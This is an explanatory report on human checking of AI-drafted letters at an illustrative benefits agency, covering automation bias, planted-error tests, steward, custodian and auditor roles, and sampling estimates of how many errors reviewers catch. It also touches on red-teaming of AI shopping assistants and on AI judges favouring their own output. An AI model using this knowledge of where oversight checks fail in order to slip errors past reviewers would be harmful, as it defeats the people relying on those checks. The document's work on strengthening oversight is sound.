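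The article usefully describes how review can decay, but its sample is unknown, so it is not evidence of how common this is. Heavier work also doesn't necessarily increase the number of mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts adopted wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further off under pressure. The researchers had too little data for a formal test, so this is only a hint. If it applied to the agency, counting missed errors would not reveal the damage, and someone would also have to record the size of each error.

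### Remedies

Marking doubtful advice has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three other language models. The group given this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

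The true gain could therefore be small. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The lights also rated a whole recommendation, whereas an officer would need to know which sentence of a letter to doubt. The lights are only as reliable as the models that produce them, and the judges that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at detecting omissions. An officer might stop checking a letter with no appeal deadline because it has a green light, and an average gain across six cases does not rule that out.

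Links to sources can help and harm. In the CORA study, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one source that supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Doctors used this support to judge CORA's answers. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they took its answer in 93 of 121 cases where they saw support and in 17 of 50 where they saw none.

When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the same habit led to mistakes. Doctors who saw no support for the wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the supported wrong answers may have been on harder questions. At the agency, an officer might open the link in a letter and find that the cited regulation is about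 changes in earnings, as the letter says, but it may still not apply to this claimant. The link saves her from searching for the regulation, but she still has to check it against the facts of the case.

Explanations have a worse record. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. If a drafting system adds a paragraph explaining the £365 figure, the officer has more text to check and may be more likely to accept the figure.

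Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. The CORA study had every doctor judge first, so it does not show that this order helped. It does show the method's limits, since doctors still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Judging first also takes time. If an officer had to write each letter before reading the AI's draft, the agency would have no use for the draft. But she can first look up the new amount and list the points the letter must contain, which takes a couple of minutes and covers the errors that matter most.

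Training seems less effective than its popularity suggests. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In the Indian survey, students who had noticed a fabricated citation reported checking more often. Encountering one may teach more than a warning does, but these students may have noticed the fabrications because they were already checking.

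Planting known errors in everyday work would ensure that officers regularly see errors. If the agency added an error to one letter in fifty, an officer reading 200 letters a week would see about four, even if the drafting system had become very reliable. The experiments show that planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch them. But none compared people who expected planted errors with people who did not, so they don't show whether the practice keeps reviewers alert.

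The evidence for limiting how many outputs a person reviews each day is also indirect. Lijo's search model implies that officers with less time per letter will find fewer errors. The programmers consistently commented on three reviews a month, which suggests that people don't do more careful reading when they have more to review. But none of these studies randomly gave some reviewers a lighter load and compared what they caught. The agency would be calculating its daily limit from the minutes a check takes, and would have to find out for itself whether reviewers then caught a larger share of the errors.

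### Treating human review as a control to test

Drug companies have to show that their equipment and software work before they rely on them. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, would extend this requirement to the people who review the agents' work. Under the framework, human review is a control, like an access restriction or an alarm, and the company has to validate it as part of the workflow.

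The framework begins by scoring the risk of a use as if no controls existed:

*R* = *A* × *M*<sub>reversibility</sub> × *M*<sub>transparency</sub> × *M*<sub>patient</sub>

*A* runs from 1, for a system that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers raise the score when an action is hard to undo, when people cannot easily reconstruct how the system reached its result, and when patients could be harmed. For example, a system that plans and carries out studies of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which puts it in the high-risk class. People must approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report, but those approvals don't lower the initial score. A company can count human review only afterwards, when it works out what risk remains.

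The company then has to establish whether a reviewer could stop a failure. Burugupalli and colleagues regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information and authority, and a chance to act before the harm occurs. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may reject an absurd one but will not notice that the system failed to retrieve an important study. If she approves too early, she has little control over what the system does next. The test therefore has to cover what her screen shows and when she sees it, as well as her skill.

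The proposal draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts, and describes its multipliers as illustrative. It applies the framework to four uses to show how it classifies them, but this does not establish that companies that test their reviewers this way let fewer errors through. The reasoning is still hard to fault, because an organisation that has never tested a check can only guess what share of errors it catches. The draft Annex 22 on medicines manufacturing would similarly have manufacturers monitor the performance of people who check AI outputs.

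The agency could run such a test cheaply. Over a month, someone other than the officers would put 50 errors into the 10,000 drafts, keep a list of them, and stop any of the faulty letters that an officer approves from going out. The errors should resemble real ones, including missing deadlines and misapplied regulations as well as wrong amounts. They should also be spread thinly, because officers who found twice as many mistakes as usual might start reading more carefully. Fifty planted errors would double an error rate of 5% among 1,000 drafts, but raise it only to 5.5% among 10,000.

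If officers find 30 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 53% to 67%. Fifty errors are enough to tell a good check from a useless one, but not to rank individual officers, who might see only four or five each. The agency should also count how many correct letters the officers wrongly changed.

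The catch rate for each type of error may be more useful than the overall rate. Suppose officers caught 24 of 25 wrong amounts but only 6 of 25 missing deadlines. Telling them to read more carefully would probably achieve little. A template that always includes the deadline would remove most of the problem, and officers could then concentrate on errors that a template can't prevent.

The agency also has to decide before the test what result would count as a failure. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and the agency will tolerate one in 1% of the letters it sends, its officers need to catch 80% of those errors. If they catch only 60%, the agency would have to improve the drafts, add a different kind of check or stop using AI for those letters. The result applies only to the system the officers were checking, so the agency needs to repeat the test after a major update. Officers who have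 learned to look for missing deadlines may not notice different errors in the new version.

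## The steward and the custodian

The steward decides when the agency should repeat its test with planted errors, and the custodian keeps the results for comparison with the next test. An officer with forty letters to check each day can't also do either job. Both titles come from data management, where organisations use them to divide the work of looking after their databases.

### The two titles in data management

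The UK Central Digital and Data Office's *Data Ownership in Government*, a 2023 model for government departments, has three roles. A data owner is a senior person accountable for the meaning, content, quality and distribution of a dataset. A data steward does the daily work that follows from the owner's decisions, such as maintaining the glossary of definitions, monitoring quality, and investigating and fixing faults. A data custodian captures, stores and disposes of the data, enforces the owner's rules on access, and makes sure people can audit any changes. According to the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Data Governance Roles*, the custodian is concerned with how an organisation stores data rather than why.

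Suppose two of the agency's offices hold different earnings figures for the same claimant. If one office recorded her pay before tax and the other recorded it after tax, the steward has to decide what "earnings" means and have the wrong entries corrected. If both offices entered the same figure and a faulty transfer between databases changed one of them, the custodian has to repair the transfer and restore the figure.

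In the UK model, the owner answers for the meaning and quality of data and the steward carries out the work, although people often assign that responsibility to the steward. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Data Governance Roles Posters* describe the same delegation. The consultant Seiner (2025), in *AI and Data Governance Roles That Match Your Organization's Need*, prefers "steward" to "owner" and defines a data steward as someone held formally accountable for their relationship to the data. The agency's steward similarly combines the two roles, because she sets the rules for checking and keeps them working.

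The roles change somewhat when they move from data to AI outputs. A database record stays the same until someone changes it, but an AI system may word two letters differently when given the same instructions. The steward therefore looks after the rules officers use to judge letters, rather than the letters themselves. The custodian has to keep a record of what went into each letter as well as the finished text, because anyone investigating a mistake will need that information.

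### What the steward does

The steward first assigns each use of AI to a tier. If her own unit does the checking, she may be tempted to choose too low a tier to save her officers time. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) has an assessing officer complete the assessment and an approving officer approve it, including the risk ratings. The benefits agency could likewise have someone outside the steward's unit approve her tiers.

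She then writes the acceptance criteria, the conditions a letter must meet before an officer may release it. The Australian guidance recommends that criteria for AI systems be specific, objective and verifiable, which is also a good standard for a single letter. "The amount matches the payment record on the day of release" and "the letter gives the last day to appeal" both meet it. "The letter must be accurate and clear" does not, because two officers could reasonably disagree about whether a letter passes. Clarity is harder to specify, but the steward could require that a colleague who doesn't know the case can say, after one reading, what the claimant will receive and from when.

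The steward also chooses and trains the validators. Under the Australian guidance, people who operate an AI system should know its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its outputs correctly, be aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and know when to override them. The guidance also suggests assessing these people's skills, which seems wise because planted errors lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour course. The steward could give every candidate the same forty letters, twenty of which contain one error each. A candidate who finds only three of the errors is not ready to check letters alone, but the test is too short to show whether someone who finds thirteen is better than someone who finds eleven.

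Once letters are going out, the steward reviews the errors that keep recurring. She needs to estimate how many errors the officers missed as well as count the corrections in the review log. Suppose that in one month the officers corrected 240 wrong amounts and 60 missing appeal deadlines. If a test with planted errors has shown that officers catch 96% of wrong amounts but only 24% of missing deadlines, the drafts probably contained about 250 of each. About 10 letters therefore went out with a wrong amount and about 190 without a deadline, so the steward should start with the missing deadlines, even though the log shows four times as many wrong amounts.

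Finally, she reopens the tier when the model or its use changes. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, Australian agencies must formally revalidate an assessment after a material change in the scope, usage or operation of an AI use case, and they may add their own triggers. The benefits agency could add triggers for a new model version, a rewritten prompt and a new source of claimant data. It also needs a fixed review date, because some changes are gradual and unannounced. For example, caseworkers who begin to rely on meeting notes when deciding claims are unlikely to think of this as a new use of AI.

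### What the custodian does

For every letter, the custodian keeps the prompt, the documents that staff attached, the name and version of the model, the draft, the approved text and the review log. Without the draft, nobody could tell whether a wrong amount in a letter came from the system or from an officer's edits. If the error was already in the draft, the agency can use the prompt and attachments to check whether the system misread the right earnings statement or correctly read the wrong one. *Understanding Australia's AI Governance Risk and Assurance Framework* (Bennett, 2025) recommends keeping records of human oversight, change logs and model testing reports.

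The supplier may hold some of these records. In Virginia's scheme, a data custodian can be an outside supplier, and the Australian guidance tells agencies that buy a model to find out how the supplier handles versions and to specify which records it will provide. The agency has to do both before it signs the contract. If the supplier replaces the model without changing the product's name, the custodian's records will look the same before and after.

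The custodian also controls access but doesn't decide who should have it. In the UK model, the owner specifies the access policy and the custodian implements it. At the agency, the steward might decide that only trained validators may approve letters, that they must be able to open the payment record, and that nobody may edit an approved letter. The custodian would then set the permissions.

He also has to make sure the agency sends the version the officer approved. He can lock each approved file and set the mailing system to reject any letter whose fingerprint differs from the one in the approval record. A written instruction not to edit approved letters would be cheaper, but it would depend on all staff remembering it.

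### Other uses of the same titles

Organisations define these titles differently even within data management. In the NSW Government's *NSW Data Governance Toolkit* (2021), the person usually known as the data custodian is a director who sets the standards for a set of data, decides how people may use and share it, and approves changes. This custodian does much of what a data owner does in London. The data steward manages the data from day to day and controls access to it. In New Zealand, data.govt.nz's *Data and Information Management Roles and Responsibilities* also makes custodians accountable senior managers. The NSW toolkit describes each role by its function because agencies across the state use many variants of the titles.

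*The case for appointing an 'AI custodian' for AI governance*, an opinion article by Piotr Foitzik for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, proposes a custodian who would do mostly what the benefits agency's steward does. Foitzik is a Polish attorney working in corporate privacy (IAPP, *Piotr Foitzik*). The custodian would enter each AI system in an inventory, with its source, use and basic technical details, then lead an assessment of its effects on matters such as human rights, safety and privacy, and of the human oversight it needs. They would stay responsible for the system's compliance until the organisation retires it. They would decide on low and medium risks themselves and pass high ones to more senior people, while an ethics committee would discuss the most serious matters.

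Of these tasks, only the inventory clearly belongs to the agency's custodian. Foitzik's custodian needs to understand the basics of the technology but doesn't have to be a technical expert, whereas in the UK model the data custodian should have in-depth knowledge of the system that holds the data. Foitzik's list of the custodian's duties doesn't include keeping prompts, drafts or approved texts. If an agency appointed an AI custodian on his model and assumed from the title that this person would keep those records, it might end up with nobody keeping them.

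Foitzik's main argument is still good. Lawyers, security staff and technical staff all contribute to an assessment, so one person has to make sure that they finish it. He presents the post as one of many possible solutions and offers no evidence that organisations with one do better. Seiner uses "AI Data Steward" in yet another sense, for someone who oversees the data used to train a model. The agency bought its model ready-made, so it has no training data to oversee.

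### Role schemes in Australia and the United States

Australia's pilot AI assurance framework, which volunteer agencies tried out between September and November 2024, used neither title. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, an agency had to name who was responsible for applying each AI system's outputs, including any decisions based on them, who monitored the system's performance and safety, and who governed the data used to run, train or validate it. The framework recommended that, where feasible, no one person hold all three roles.

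At the benefits agency, the officer who checks and releases a letter is the closest match to the person responsible for applying outputs, and the steward does most of the performance monitoring. Data governance covers only part of the custodian's work. It includes the earnings records the system reads, but not clearly the approved letters or the review logs. The agency could have filled all three posts and still had nobody responsible for making sure it sent the approved version.

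The AI impact assessment tool has since replaced the pilot framework, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start applying it to AI uses within the scope of government policy. The new tool's guidance suggests recording who is responsible for seven matters. As well as the pilot's three, these include the decision to use the system, its design and maintenance, normal control over starting and stopping it, and stopping it urgently to prevent harm. The guidance says the list creates no new required roles, and suggests spreading the work among several officers where feasible so that too much doesn't rest on one person. None of the seven is expressly about keeping approved outputs.

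Some other roles are compulsory, including an assessing officer and an approving officer for every impact assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* also requires agencies to designate one or more officials accountable for implementing the government's AI policy, and an accountable use case owner for each use within scope. The use case owner resembles the steward, because the role is attached to a use rather than to a piece of software. The agency's *Standard for accountability* allows owners to delegate their actions to other suitable staff, much as a data owner delegates to a data steward.

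The Digital Transformation Agency has given each of its own IT systems a system owner and each of its AI uses an executive sponsor. These roles are close to those of custodian and steward, except that the two are jointly responsible for making sure staff implement AI safely. Joint responsibility encourages them to talk to each other, but each may assume the other is watching the error rate.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its appendix *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* groups the work by stages in a system's life, and the steward's tasks fall under several headings. Regular assessment of outputs comes under operation and monitoring, while tracking errors and retesting after updates come under "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Governance and oversight belong to managers with legal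 authority, including the board.

The appendix is more useful for deciding whom to consult than for assigning jobs. Under operation and monitoring alone, it lists system operators, users, auditors, compliance experts, managers and researchers, among others. An agency could involve all of them and still not know who should have noticed that letters were getting worse. The appendix also says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. Because this recommendation is about work on the system, it doesn't cover whether an officer who checks letters may also write the rules for checking them.

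### Three failures at the agency

Suppose the supplier updates its model, and the share of drafts with a harmful error rises from 5% to 8%. If officers still catch 60% of the errors, the number of harmful letters sent each month rises from 200 to 320. The letters look much as they did before, so no officer notices the change.

The steward should notice, because the log will normally show more corrections. Officers who check 2,500 letters a week would have corrected about 75 before the update and about 120 after it. Chance would rarely move the weekly figure by more than about 17, so one week's log would be enough to alert her. But if every new error were a missing deadline, which officers catch only 24% of the time, corrections would rise only to about 93, and she might well put that down to a bad week. She therefore needs to know about the update so that she can rerun a set of past cases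 with known answers.

That information has to come from the custodian, who records model versions. In the UK model, data custodians report problems to the steward and assess how system changes will affect the data. If the agency's custodian logs the new version number but tells nobody, both people have done their assigned tasks and the bad letters still go out. The agency has to require him to tell the steward before a new version goes into use, or on the same day if the supplier gives no warning. It also has to decide who can halt the drafting. The steward is better placed to judge whether the errors justify a halt, but the custodian should be able to stop the system when he can't reach her.

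In the second failure, an officer approves a letter on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague opens the file, asks the AI system to soften the tone, and saves the result under the same name. The system drops the sentence about appeals, and the agency posts the letter on Wednesday. The Florida lawyer in *JMOR* blamed a similar mix-up of versions for his false citations. The steward's criteria were sound and the officer applied them correctly, so more training for either would not have helped. The custodian should have made the approved file impossible to overwrite. A history of changes would show who had altered the letter, but only after the claimant had received it.

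The steward must decide which changes need new approval. If correcting a postcode means repeating the whole check, staff will look for ways around the lock. She could let an officer approve a corrected address after comparing it with the current record, but require a full check whenever the AI system has rewritten any of the text. The custodian then builds that rule into the software.

The third failure comes to light when a claimant complains, eight months after her payment fell, that nobody told her she could appeal. The agency still has the letter, which contains no deadline. But the system has deleted the draft and the review log, so nobody can find out whether the model left the deadline out, whether a colleague removed it later, or whether the officer looked for it. The agency can apologise to her, but it doesn't know what to fix.

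The custodian is at fault if he deleted the log early. But he may have followed a rule to delete logs after six months, which the agency could have copied from the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for system logs. In the UK model, the data owner makes sure that a suitable retention schedule exists, and the custodian disposes of data in line with it. At the agency, the steward would therefore be at fault for setting a period shorter than the time claimants have to complain. She can't keep every log for ever, because the logs contain details of people's earnings and households. She could set the period at the longest time allowed for a complaint plus the time needed to investigate one, and the custodian could suspend deletion for any case in dispute.

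### One person in several roles

Many organisations are too small to separate these jobs. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people, 12 of them owners or founders, from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The interviewees found drafting with AI fairly easy and put more effort into making a draft safe to send to a client, which the researchers call "release work".

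In many cases one person did all of it, in effect writing and applying their own acceptance criteria. A financial consultant cross-checked every response before using it. A sales and marketing lead found that the links an AI tool gave as sources led to missing pages, and had to research the claims again to be able to defend them. Some people also limited what they would hand over. The research and development lead at a printing firm, for example, did not hand over financial decisions.

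At a Kenyan law firm, a partner acted as a steward by telling staff to treat AI only as a starting point and to go back to statutes and other primary sources. A librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the legislation, which made lawyers less likely to verify a draft against a repealed law.

The study shows that one person can do release work alone, but it doesn't show how well. The researchers relied on people's accounts of their own habits and did not measure how many errors reached clients. They recruited regular AI users through professional networks and interviewed them in English. The tools have also changed a great deal since 2023. Some of the accounts suggest where working alone is risky. One business partner used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where they lacked deep experience, and a trainer in the power sector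 warned that people can't review output outside their expertise. A consultant gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the answers, but Abdulhamid and colleagues caution that similar tools can share blind spots, so agreement between them is no substitute for verification.

The five practices identified in the study do not include recording which version was sent or what someone checked. An owner who writes and sends everything may see no need for such a record until a client disputes a document. The researchers suggest that software could produce an evidence trail with each draft, listing the source of each claim and when it was retrieved. That would do some of the custodian's work for a small business, but a list of sources would not show that anyone had read them.

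A steward can also act as custodian without much harm. *Suggested roles and responsibilities* (2025), the College of Policing's guidance for police forces, has a product manager take over both the ongoing monitoring of an AI tool and the role of information asset owner, the person responsible for a body of information. IT staff can supply the technical knowledge she lacks. However, a steward who overlooked a rise in errors could also delete the evidence, so the log should let people add entries but not change or remove them.

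One person can be both steward and validator, but this is riskier than separating the roles. An officer who sees the errors every day will know which criteria need work. But if she doesn't know that a letter must mention appeals, she will leave this out of the criteria, approve letters without it and record no errors. She could also lower the tier when she is busy. Combining the roles is acceptable if somebody else approves the tier and occasionally plants errors in the drafts she checks.

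A validator should not have a custodian's power to alter the records of her own checks. If she approved a letter without reading it, she could add a detailed review entry after the claimant complained, or replace the approved text with a corrected one. Even if she is honest, nobody can confirm it from records she could have changed. A similar problem arises if the supplier of the drafting system keeps the only copy of the logs, because it could alter or delete evidence that its own update caused errors.

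For meeting notes, one person can hold all three roles, since errors usually do little harm. A sole trader has to hold all three, but can at least use an email service that keeps a dated copy of every email sent. In a branch of the agency with three staff, two caseworkers can check each other's letters and the manager can act as steward, while head office keeps the logs where none of the three can change them.

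## The auditor

Head office keeps those logs partly so that an auditor can use them. A validator checks whether a letter is right before it goes out, while an auditor examines, usually afterwards, whether officers did the checking and whether it finds errors. She does not release or refuse letters. If she finds a wrong one, she reports it and an officer corrects it.

The auditor also tests the steward's and custodian's work. If the steward left the appeal deadline off the checklist, every officer may follow it and still approve letters that omit the deadline. The auditor therefore has to compare letters with both the agency's own criteria and what the law requires it to tell claimants. To test the custodian, she might pick ten letters, ask him for the prompt, attachments, draft and approved text of each, and compare the approved file's fingerprint with that of the letter the agency posted.

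### The Three Lines Model

Organisations often describe an auditor's position using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line provides the organisation's services and manages the risks of doing so. The second line helps the first manage those risks by offering expertise, monitoring the work and challenging it. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of how well the other two are managing risk. The IIA dropped the words "of defence" from the model's name in 2020, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026).

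The agency's validators belong in the first line, its steward in the second and its auditor in the third. The custodian is harder to place. Storing letters and logs is first-line work, because the IIA counts back-office support as part of that line. But the IIA also lists technology security among the aims of the second line, and the custodian works towards that when he controls who can open or change a file.

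The lines are roles rather than departments, and one person can work in both the first and the second, so the model allows a steward to check letters as well. It is stricter about audit, which must be independent of management. A steward can usefully recheck a few letters each week, but the IIA considers second-line staff "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. The steward also wrote the criteria and trained the officers, so a bad result would reflect on her. Internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their head, and they need free access to people and records.

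They also decline to give assurance on work they are, or recently were, responsible for. The agency's auditor may advise the steward that the checklist omits the appeal deadline, but if she writes the new checklist herself, somebody else should audit it. She doesn't have to avoid the officers, though. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, points out that independence does not mean complete isolation, and she would struggle to understand the letters without talking to the people who check them.

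The IIA replaced its paper on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the core structure remains, and auditors still may not take over management's decisions. Under the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the auditors' independence. Protecht doubts that safeguards resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work, and suggests that the new documents could be read as an expansion of internal audit into risk managers' work. Protecht sells software to risk managers, so it has an interest in that argument, but the worry about self-review is reasonable. In a small agency, the head of audit may be the only person who knows much about AI, and so may end up setting the tiers. The board should then ask an outsider to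 audit the tiers.

### Reading the log or rechecking the letters

Suppose officers have checked 1,000 letters, corrected harmful errors in 20 and passed the other 980 unchanged. The agency has sent them all.

One way to audit this is to read the log. For each letter, the auditor finds an officer's name, a time, a version number, and ticks against the amount, the regulation and the appeal deadline. She reports that officers checked every letter. Her report is somewhat useful, because she would have noticed letters that went out without approval, or an officer who approved forty letters in eight minutes. But she can't tell whether the 20 corrections mean that only 2% of the drafts were wrong or that the officers missed most of the errors, because they would have ticked the same boxes in both cases.

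The alternative is to check some of the letters again from scratch. The auditor draws a random sample of 200 from the 980 herself, because a manager might choose tidy cases. She compares each letter with the payment record as it stood on the day of release, because the claimant's earnings may have changed since. She does not read the officer's notes until she has reached her own view. She finds harmful errors in six letters, or 3%.

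If the rest of the 980 are like the sample, about 29 of them contain a harmful error. Adding the 20 that officers corrected gives about 49 errors in the original drafts, of which the officers caught 20, or roughly 40%. In general, if officers correct *k* letters and pass *N* unchanged, and the auditor finds *x* wrong in a sample of *n*, then

catch rate ≈ *k* ÷ (*k* + *N* × *x* ÷ *n*)

The agency's assumption that 5% of drafts contain a harmful error looks about right, but its assumption that officers catch 60% of them looks too high. About 2.9% of the letters it sent were wrong, rather than the 2% it expected. At £20,000 per wrong letter, the expected harm from 1,000 letters is about £590,000 instead of £400,000. The check is still well worth its cost, since it costs £30 a letter and prevents about £400 of loss.

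The auditor has identified only six of the 29 wrong letters, so about 23 unidentified claimants probably have one too. Having officers recheck the remaining 780 letters would cost £23,400, not much more than the harm from a single wrong letter, so the agency should do it if there is still time to correct the errors. It should use different officers and tell them what the auditor found, because the original officers might miss the same things again. If the auditor rechecked the letters herself, she would be acting as a validator and could not later audit the result.

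### How far to trust a sample of 200

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for six errors in 200 letters is about 1.1% to 6.4%, which means 11 to 63 wrong letters among the 980 and a catch rate between about 24% and 65%. The true range is slightly narrower because the auditor has read a fifth of the batch. The agency therefore can't rule out the 60% it assumed, but it can be fairly sure that its officers are catching less than the 80% needed to keep harmful errors down to 1% of letters.

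A larger sample from a larger batch would give a more precise estimate. Suppose officers corrected 200 of a month's 10,000 letters, and the auditor rechecked 800 of the 9,800 they passed and found 24 wrong. The estimated share of wrong letters that officers caught would again be about 40%, but the interval would be narrower, from about a third to a half, and would exclude 60%. Rechecking 800 letters would cost £24,000, compared with £6,000 for 200, even if the auditor worked as fast as an officer.

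The interval allows only for chance in sampling, and other mistakes can bias the estimate. If the auditor finds only 80% of the errors in the letters she reads, about 37 of the 980 are wrong and the officers' catch rate is nearer 35%. She should also recheck the 20 corrected letters, because some corrections may have been unnecessary. If four of those letters were right to begin with, the officers caught only 16 errors, which would also lower the rate to about 35%. The auditor can also mark a correct letter as wrong, so somebody should recheck any error the officer disputes. Dropping one of the six errors she found would raise the estimate to 45%.

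Errors that both the officers and the auditor miss are the hardest to allow for, because they make the catch rate look better than it is, and reading more letters doesn't correct this. Planted errors avoid this problem, but only a recheck finds the errors that the drafting system actually makes.

### Independent of whom, and of what

An auditor can report to the board and still lack the independence that matters most for AI. If she rechecks the 200 letters by asking the drafting system whether they are correct, she has no stake in the answer, but the system may repeat its own mistakes. The IIA's rules concern her place in the organisation, while Tam's protocol for national statistical offices concerns what she compares the work with.

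In Tam's protocol, a methodologist designs a statistical method and sets in advance how accurate it must be. An AI assistant then writes the code and runs the simulations, and an auditor checks the results against something the assistant did not generate. Tam says people skip the auditor's role most often, and distinguishes three levels of independence for it.

The weakest check is a fresh session of the same AI system, which can catch slips that the first session made by not rereading its own work, but not a mistake that the model tends to make every time. Using another company's model avoids the blind spots peculiar to the first one, but the check still relies on AI reasoning. The strongest check uses something outside AI, such as real data with a known answer or a person who had no part in the work. Tam requires a check at least as strong as using another company's model.

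Tam's auditor must finish her work before the statistical office can adopt a method. In the agency's terms, she is closer to a validator, or to the people who certify a tool under the FRC's guidance, because the office will use the method many times. If the agency appointed only this kind of auditor, it would have another check before use and nobody to find out later whether its checks work. But Tam's levels are just as useful for an audit done after use, because they describe the evidence rather than when the audit happens.

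His case study shows how hard the levels are to reach. He developed a sampling method with an AI system's help and had a second session of the same kind of system review the code. He acknowledges that this is independence only in the weak sense. Another part of the study did better. His method produces ranges that should contain the true employment rate 95% of the time, but for New South Wales they did so in only 70% of 50 test samples. He found the cause, changed the model and reran the same 50 samples, and the ranges then contained the true rate in 98% of them.

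But he had used those samples to diagnose the fault, so they were a poor test of the repair. He drew 50 new ones and analysed them with separately written code in another programming language. The ranges contained the true rate in 43 of the 50 new samples (86%), with a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 94%. Tam writes that this interval contains the 95% target, but its upper limit is just below 95%. His repair clearly helped, but it probably did not bring New South Wales up to the target.

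The agency could fool itself in the same way. If the steward rewrites the checklist to catch the six errors the auditor found, officers who use it on the same 200 letters will probably find all six. To learn whether the new checklist works, the auditor needs to test it on letters that weren't used in writing it.

### One AI system checking another

People already use one AI system to check another. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. In it, 36% said they cross-checked outputs with a different AI tool, and only 29% said they verified outputs most of the time. If the tools come from different companies, cross-checking reaches Tam's middle level. How much it adds depends on how often the two tools make the same mistake.

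A fresh session of the same system will probably repeat some of the original session's mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such checks amount to AI evaluating AI "with no external ground truth". If a model has learned an error from its training data, asking it again will produce the same error. They also cite research in which models often did worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and research in which models acting as judges favoured their own output. This is strong evidence against relying on a fresh session as a check.

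The study by Liu and colleagues is weaker evidence against using another company's model, because it does not measure how often different companies' models make the same errors. But the same text can mislead both companies' models. Suppose the appeal period for the agency's benefit changed from two months to one last year, and most websites still give the old period. Both models may accept a letter that gives claimants two months. The officer can find the correct period in the regulation.

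Models may also share a weakness without making the same errors. All the AI judges that Fox and colleagues compared were worse at detecting missing facts than added ones, so an auditor who replaced one judge with another could easily have the same trouble with omitted deadlines. Checking tools can contain made-up information too. Tam found a made-up figure in an early version of a script for testing his method on real data, and he removed it before drawing any conclusions.

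Help from AI can still make human auditors more productive. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in AI shopping assistants, which is what "auditing" often means in research on AI. AI helpers suggested things to try, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. With this help, 14.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.0% without it, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. They also often accepted the helper's verdicts and draft reports with few changes. Some of those verdicts were no doubt right, but an auditor who accepts them by habit has the same automation bias she is supposed to look for in the officers.

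Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what an AI-assisted audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings. They thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation.

At the agency, AI is better suited to choosing letters for the auditor than to replacing her. Suppose another company's model reads all 980 passed letters and flags 60. The auditor checks those and finds 12 wrong. She also draws 200 of the 920 unflagged letters at random and finds four wrong, which implies about 18 among all 920. Her estimate of the total is then about 30, much as before, but she has found 16 wrong letters instead of six after reading only 60 more. She can't drop the random sample to save time, because without it she couldn't estimate how many errors the model missed and might report that officers had missed only 12.

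### Outside audits of AI developers

The agency's auditor works for the agency and tests its checking of AI outputs. Some new American rules concern a different kind of auditor, an outsider who audits the companies that develop AI models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that its models will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with these rules. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses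 its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill's audit duty as a step beyond laws that relied on developers' own documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California and New York law contain no such duty. It puts the maximum penalty under the Illinois law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

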